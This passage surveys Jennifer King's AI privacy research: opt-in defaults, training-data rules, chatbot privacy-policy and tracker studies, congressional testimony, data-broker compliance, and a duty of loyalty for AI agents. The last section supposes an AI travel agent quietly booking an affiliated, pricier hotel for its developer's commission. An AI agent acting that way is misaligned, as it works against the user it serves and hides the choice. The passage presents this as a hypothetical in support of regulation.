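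King and Meinhardt found similar weaknesses in rules governing algorithms. The GDPR and California law give people some rights to avoid fully automated decisions about matters such as credit or jobs. A job applicant who opts out may get a human reviewer who is more biased than the software, and the applicant has no way of knowing. These rules may also fail to cover generative AI that makes no decisions about anyone. Companies must sometimes assess a product's privacy risks in advance, but they often do so after gathering the data, and without an outside standard they judge themselves by their own criteria.

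Much of this may be a failure of enforcement, since a regulator that strictly applied the limits on collection and reuse could already stop a good deal of AI training on personal data. King and Meinhardt accepted that these limits should help if regulators define them clearly. But they argued that only egregious violations are easy to prove, because nobody has agreed how much data is too much. They also thought that even with better enforcement, companies would still have far more power over collection than individuals.

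### Opt-in by default

King and Meinhardt's first proposal was to make opt-in the default. Companies would have to start every account on its most private settings and let users loosen them. Regulators would decide what companies could ask users to opt into, or set limits through a duty of loyalty, a legal obligation to act in users' interests and not against them for the company's own gain.

Their main evidence was a change Apple made in version 14.5 of the iPhone's operating system. An app could now track users across other companies' apps and websites only if they agreed when they first opened it. By one estimate, about 70 percent refused. Before the change, users who wanted to refuse tracking had to find the setting and switch it on themselves.

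23andMe's customers, by contrast, had readily opted in to research, most likely because they believed they were helping to develop medicines, whereas iPhone users saw little benefit in being tracked for advertising. Requiring opt-in may therefore be most effective at limiting uses of data that are hard to make attractive. An AI developer might get many more people to agree if it asked them to help improve a chatbot or contribute to medical progress.

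The best-known failure of opt-in is the cookie banner. After a 2002 European directive, websites began asking visitors to approve cookies, the small files that let a site recognize a browser. King and Meinhardt called the results a prime example of consent fatigue, with people facing the same question on site after site, whether the risk was large or trivial. Solove's objection in *Murky Consent* (2024) is more fundamental. He regards consent as largely a fiction under both American and European privacy law, yet it makes otherwise unlawful collection legitimate. If he is right, more opt-in screens would increase companies' legal protection without improving users' understanding.

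In reply, King and Meinhardt proposed automating the choice. People would set their preferences once, and software would send them to every site. A browser signal called Global Privacy Control already did this for Californians who did not want companies to sell their data. But it worked only in browsers, not all browsers supported it, and it handled only opt-outs. Progress since then has been slow. The engineering association IEEE published a standard for machine-readable personal privacy terms in January 2026 after nine years of work, according to ProjectVRM (2026). A proposed addition to the GDPR would require websites to respect automated signals once standards are available. Automation would deal with fatigue but only partly answer Solove, because people would still have to understand the preferences they set.

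Requiring opt-in could also burden developers. CEPA, a Washington think tank, acknowledges that AI may threaten people's autonomy but points out that it also speeds up learning and deepens our understanding of the world. Making data scarcer could slow those benefits. King and Meinhardt doubted that opt-in would cripple companies that depend on data. They acknowledged that it might slow some AI progress, but said this could be "a feature, not a bug" given concerns about safety. A reader who expects large medical benefits from AI and is less worried about its dangers has little reason to accept that answer.

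### The AI data supply chain

The second proposal was to regulate training data from collection to deletion. Developers would document where they got the data and, if it concerned individuals, whether those people had consented. Regulators could then check whether a company had reused data for a purpose nobody agreed to. At the time, people generally had no way to find out whether a model's training data included information about them.

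King and Meinhardt themselves raised the most serious difficulty, that "it's hard to compete with free and unregulated data". A developer that follows strict rules may lose to one in a country without them. King and Meinhardt wanted governments and private funders to pay for ethically sourced datasets, so that responsible data would become cheaper and less risky to use. To show that developers might manage without scraping everything, they cited TinyStories, a small artificial dataset from which small models had learned to write coherent English at a young child's level. That result is far from showing that a leading model could be trained the same way.

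Deletion is also a problem because removing a record from a dataset does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it, and retraining is expensive. Their Stanford colleague James Zou had worked on approximate deletion, which avoids retraining, but King and Meinhardt said its practical value was still an open question. They also warned that companies have a financial reason to insist that deletion is impossible. In a few cases, the FTC had made companies delete whole models built on improperly obtained data.

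They suggested trials under a regulator's supervision before lawmakers required a particular form of documentation, because the methods were immature. This was sensible, but as they acknowledged, it left the proposal without a test of when a dataset is too harmful to use. King returned to the subject with Saade in 2026 in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, which called for rules that would remove personal data from the training pipeline.

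### Data intermediaries

Their last proposal was for data intermediaries, organizations that manage people's data on their behalf. A person would tell one intermediary what they were willing to share, rather than accept the terms of hundreds of companies, and the intermediary would negotiate for all its members. It could be a trust, a cooperative or a business. King and Meinhardt preferred this to schemes that pay people for their data, because people who sell their data get a small immediate gain and may permanently lose control of it.

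This is the proposal closest to King's dissertation. A company can ignore one customer who dislikes its terms, but may have to listen to an intermediary that represents a million. An early example was Permission Slip, an app from the nonprofit Consumer Reports that lets Californians send requests to many companies from one place. It helps people use their existing rights but does not bargain for better terms.

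The idea lacked detail. King and Meinhardt did not explain who would pay for intermediaries or why a dominant company would agree to deal with them. *WEF pushes data intermediaries for privacy protection*, in Biometric Update, had also complained of a lack of detail in a similar World Economic Forum plan. Europe's experience with data portability, the right to take one's data to another service, is discouraging. People have had that right since the GDPR took effect but still cannot easily move their social media data to a competitor. King and Meinhardt replied that a standard for a core set of personal data might be easier to build, and pointed to the work on personal data stores by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web.

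An intermediary could also turn into another data broker. King and Meinhardt wanted the law to regulate intermediaries and require them to act in their members' interests. They thought an intermediary could meet this duty more easily than a technology platform could, because a platform's interests will always conflict with its customers'. That depends on how the intermediary earns its money. One that takes a share of each data deal would profit whenever its members disclosed more.

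### Government leave and the Berkeley award

In 2024 King took leave from HAI to work at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. That year UC Berkeley gave her its first Tech Integrity Award, for excellence in academic research. By the winter quarter of 2025 she was teaching a course in Stanford's communication department on dark patterns.

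## Chatbots, data brokers and AI agents, 2025 to 2026

After her government leave, King again studied how privacy rules work in practice. She and several groups of co-authors examined what chatbot developers tell users about training data and whether companies let people use their rights under the CCPA. She also returned to the duty of loyalty, this time for AI agents that act on a person's behalf.

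### What the chatbot policies disclose

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the privacy policies of six American chatbot developers. King and Kevin Klyman were the lead authors and wrote it with Emily Capstick, Tiffany Saade and Victoria Hsieh, all at Stanford. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because these companies had created the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety. By some estimates, the six had nearly 90 percent of the American chatbot market.

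For each company, the team started with the main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. They also opened a new account with each service and collected the policies they found during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. The team collected 28 documents in total, six of them from OpenAI. The CCPA requires a privacy policy to describe a company's practices comprehensively, but in nearly every case the secondary documents described practices that were missing from the main policy.

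The researchers coded the documents by hand, labeling passages by the practices they described. They took most of their categories from the CCPA and some from the GDPR, and added others for practices specific to AI, such as training on chats. A second team member reviewed each person's coding.

| Developer and chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely | Trains on teenagers' chats |
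|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Apparently | Not specified | Yes | Apparently |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes | No | No accounts under 18 |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Unclear | No | If the teenager opts in |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Apparently |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently |

The paper's main findings are that all six companies appear to train on chats by default, half keep them indefinitely, at least two seem to offer no opt-out, and four appear to train on children's chats. The evidence on Amazon's training is weaker because its written policies did not mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice in the chat window. The paper is also inconsistent about Google, listing an opt-out in the summary table but describing no clear one in the text. The count of "at least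 two" holds either way, because Meta and Amazon specified no opt-out.

The finding on children is the weakest. Google trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in. The team inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI train on teenagers' chats because the companies accepted users from the age of 13 and did not mention treating them differently. This inference is especially uncertain for Amazon, which the summary table lists as not accepting minors.

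The team took a later policy into account only for Anthropic. The company had trained on conversations only if users opted in, but in August 2025 it announced that it would train on them unless users opted out, and the researchers updated their analysis before publication. Under the May policies, five of the six companies would have counted as training on chats by default. Under its new policy, Anthropic would keep chats for five years, or for 30 days if the user opted out of training.

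The companies gave business customers better terms, typically excluding their chats from training unless the customer opted in, so an opt-in chatbot service was evidently feasible. Only Microsoft described removing identifying details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training.

The study is best read as an account of what the six companies allow themselves to do, since it doesn't establish what they actually do. King and colleagues treated "may use" as evidence of use unless a company explicitly ruled it out, but lawyers often reserve rights that a company never exercises. The study may also have missed some safeguards, because a developer might filter out personal data without mentioning it.

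The policies also change often. In September 2026, ABC News reported in *AI chatbots and privacy* that the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still used conversations for training, though users could delete past chats or change some settings.

### What chatbot websites send to trackers

For *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that left a user's browser on 42 chatbot platforms in May 2026, rather than rely on the policies. They typed the same questions into each general-purpose chatbot, including a request for a dentist in a particular neighborhood, and searched the outgoing traffic for their words. Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent users' prompts word for word.

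Much of this may be accidental. Many websites carry advertising and analytics scripts that read the title of each page. On a shop's website, the title might be the name of a shoe, but a chatbot's page title usually summarizes the user's question, so the script collects that summary. The consequences can still be serious. One health chatbot passed on a prompt about anxiety and trouble sleeping. Eight of the 25 general-purpose platforms sent both the conversation and the user's email address to the same company, which could then connect the two.

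The researchers tested five of the six chatbots King had studied, leaving out Amazon's. Of the five, only ChatGPT leaked titles, which went to Meta, and OpenAI removed the trackers before the researchers submitted their paper. The researchers counted only transfers to outside companies, so anything Google collected through Gemini, or Meta through Meta AI, did not count as a leak. They also accepted all tracking requests, so the results might have been different for a user who refused.

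*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reported similar leaks in a study of nine services on the web and on phones. Some providers also left links to conversations open to anyone, which let trackers read the whole exchange.

Both studies confirm that privacy policies are not a reliable guide to where data goes. Bekos and colleagues found several platforms that denied selling or sharing data for targeted advertising while advertising or analytics trackers on their sites collected parts of conversations. Neither study can show which chats a developer trains on.

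King's advice to users in the autumn of 2026 reflects these limits. She told ABC News that people should remove personal information from sensitive files before uploading them, use temporary chats, opt out of training where they can, and review policies regularly. At the time of her study, OpenAI kept temporary chats for 30 days and Google for three, and neither trained on them. In an August interview with the Washington Post, which Stanford HAI excerpts, she said that the browser must not be tracking the user either. This is sensible because blocking the tracking scripts would have prevented the leaks that Bekos and colleagues found.

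Advice to review the policies is less realistic. King's team had trouble working across 28 documents, and she and her co-authors wrote that the task might be practically impossible for consumers. Removing names from a chat also has limits, because the rest of it can still reveal a great deal. In October, King told Scientific American that AI systems infer things about people without telling them.

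### Testimony to Congress

On November 18, 2025, King testified in a personal capacity about chatbots before the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations. In her written statement, *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, King (2025) raised two concerns. One was that people disclose very sensitive information to chatbots, which imitate human conversation and are designed to keep users engaged, while large platforms consider how to make money from what they learn. The other was that developers train models on this information without oversight.

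HIPAA covers what a patient tells a doctor, but generally not what the same person tells a general-purpose chatbot. King expected every developer to consider putting advertisements in chats. According to Oliveira and colleagues, Reuters reported that OpenAI began an advertising pilot for some American ChatGPT users in early 2026. The pilot supports her forecast, but it does not show that OpenAI used chats to build profiles of its users, which the company had pledged not to do.

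King's concern about training is partly that models can memorize their training data. She acknowledged that researchers had demonstrated this only for text scraped from the internet, but it could plausibly happen with chats too, and it would do more harm because chats are more personal.

King made three recommendations:

- Congress should require chatbot developers to follow privacy and safety design principles, much as it sets safety standards for cars and food. These could include limits on how long and how often people chat.
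- Developers should use less personal data for training. They would document their sources, stop opting users in automatically, and remove personal information from chats. By default they would also discard whole conversations about sensitive subjects such as health.
- Developers should report standard measures of harm, including harm that users themselves describe, and give approved researchers access to chatbot training data.

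The second and third recommendations have drawbacks that King did not discuss. A developer that discarded every conversation about health would lose examples that could help it improve its answers on a subject where mistakes matter. Giving researchers access to training data would let more people read private conversations, unless the developer had first cleaned the data thoroughly.

Developers argue that training on chats benefits users. Microsoft says in its policy, which King and colleagues quote, that varied conversations help Copilot understand regional languages and cultural references. OpenAI labels its training setting "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues see this wording as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing. That seems harsh, because the statement may well be true. The benefit is a good reason to train on chats, but a weaker reason to do so by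 default, because a company could make the same case while asking for permission. 23andMe's customers readily agreed when they heard a similar argument.

By August 2026 Congress had not passed a general privacy law. House Republicans had proposed one that April that would override state privacy laws and would not let individuals sue, according to *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026). King had asked for federal legislation, but this version could leave Californians with less protection than they have now.

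### Foundation models and existing law

In April 2026 King and Saade published an HAI brief on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. They argued that existing privacy laws, including the GDPR, are "fundamentally incompatible" with how developers build these models. King had been less absolute in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, where she and Meinhardt thought the GDPR could help if regulators clarified its limits.

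Those limits are indeed hard to reconcile with gathering as much text as possible for a model that has no single purpose. But stricter enforcement of existing rules is still an alternative to new ones.

King and Saade wanted policymakers to consider measures at several stages, including removing personal data before training, being more transparent about models, building privacy protection into their design, and limiting what they can output. Combining these measures makes sense because filters will miss some personal data, and King had told Congress that blocking particular outputs can fail when a prompt is complex or when developers did not foresee the problem.

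### Data brokers and the Delete Act

California's Delete Act of 2023 requires data brokers to register with the state's privacy agency every year and publish how many privacy requests they receive. King and three collaborators studied whether brokers complied. Her collaborators were Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington; Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor; and Apoorva Panidapu, an undergraduate research assistant at Stanford's RegLab (Stanford University, 2026).

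The team read the privacy policies of all 522 registered brokers in June 2025 and again 45 days after the July 1 deadline for publishing the previous year's figures. Full compliance rose from 6 to 9 percent. About 45 percent still published no figures.

The 9 percent figure reflects a strict standard, because a broker that left out any type of request counted as noncompliant. But even for opt-outs and deletions, the most commonly reported types, only 53 percent of brokers gave a number. Brokers that did report said they fulfilled more than 80 percent of most kinds of request. Those claims are hard to check. When the state released its 2026 registry, which covered the same year, the team could compare 457 brokers across the two sources, and the figures matched exactly for only 27.

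Failing to publish statistics is also less serious than refusing to delete someone's data, so the team's second test, of how brokers handled requests, is more informative. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the request pages of 250 brokers. They drew 50 from those that reported nothing and 50 from each of four groups divided by number of requests, then weighted the results to represent all 522 brokers.

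They found that 43 percent of brokers did not let people exercise all six of their CCPA rights, and 64 percent made requests harder than necessary, for instance by requiring the same information on several forms. One opt-out involved solving eight CAPTCHAs in a row. Identity checks can prevent people from making requests in someone else's name, but 37 percent of brokers demanded them for requests for which California forbids such checks. The test did not cover whether brokers deleted the data afterwards.

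The researchers blamed the law's design as well as the brokers. A broker can be fined $200 a day for failing to register or to delete data on time, but the law sets no fine for failing to publish the figures. Individuals generally cannot sue and have to complain to the agency. The team recommended fines, a right to sue, a standard reporting format and uniform request forms. In Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data*, King said that without clear requirements and consistent financial consequences, "businesses simply won't do it".

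The Delete Act also created a platform called DROP, which lets Californians send a single deletion request to all registered brokers. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process these requests every 45 days. The CCPA's deletion right covers only data that a company collected from the person, so it is of little use against brokers, who get most of their data elsewhere. DROP also covers data from other sources and inferences about the person. More than half a million people have signed up for DROP, a little over one percent of the state's population. Independent audits of the brokers begin in 2028.

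This is closer to what King has wanted since her dissertation, because it requires much less of each individual. But it does not cover brokers that never registered, and it may come too late for data already sold. Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), the policy brief based on the study, reports that 32 brokers disclosed selling data to generative AI developers. Little is known about what the developers do with the data. The brief, published on August 11, calls for similar registration laws across the country.

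### AI agents and the duty of loyalty

An AI agent can answer questions and also carry out tasks, such as searching for a hotel, comparing prices and paying with a stored card. In *Designing Loyalty*, an HAI brief published on August 25, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) asked what happens when the company behind an agent profits from a choice that is bad for the user. Ella Genasci Smith was a research assistant at HAI, and Victor Wu was a law graduate studying for a doctorate in political science at Stanford.

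Their example is an AI travel agent that books an affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. Suppose a suitable room costs $180, while the affiliated hotel charges $220 and pays the agent's developer a 10 percent commission. If the agent books the affiliated hotel, the developer earns $22 and the traveler pays $40 more than necessary. The traveler sees a successful booking and has no reason to complain.

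Requiring the developer to disclose the commission would help only a little, because the traveler still would not know about the $180 room. Under a duty of loyalty, the developer could not let the commission steer the choice against the traveler's interests. The agent could still book the $220 room if it suited the traveler better, perhaps because it was closer to a meeting. The developer would also need informed consent to use the traveler's dates and budget for advertising or model training. The agent would have to ask before taking some high-stakes actions, such as certain financial transactions.

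There is little evidence that agents already behave this way. Genasci Smith and colleagues point to Amazon's shopping agents, which have an incentive to favor Amazon's products and advertisers, and note that Amazon does not tell users how it weighs these against the alternatives. They do not show that the agents steer anyone. They argue that lawmakers should act before companies build businesses around such conflicts, as they did with smartphone apps and personal data.

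Existing law probably does not impose this duty, because software cannot be a legal agent and users do not control developers closely enough for the ordinary law of agency to apply. Congress would have to place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. The brief proposes limiting it to tasks that a user has delegated and starting with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance, which could leave the hotel booking uncovered at first.

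Enforcement is the hardest part, because few people would sue over $40 even if they found out about it. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore wanted agents to carry digital credentials that identify the user, the company responsible and the scope of the user's permission. They also wanted to require companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, from June 2026, would set up an FTC registry of agent providers and prohibit agents from benefiting their providers in ways that harm the user. It was still a discussion draft in August.

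These measures would make it easier to trace a bad purchase to a company, but credentials do not reveal why an agent chose one hotel over another. Kolt (2026), writing in the Notre Dame Law Review, doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A regulator might be able to test these decisions without interpreting them, by running the same booking many times, with and without the commission, and checking whether the choice of hotel changed. It would need the power to make companies open their systems to such tests.
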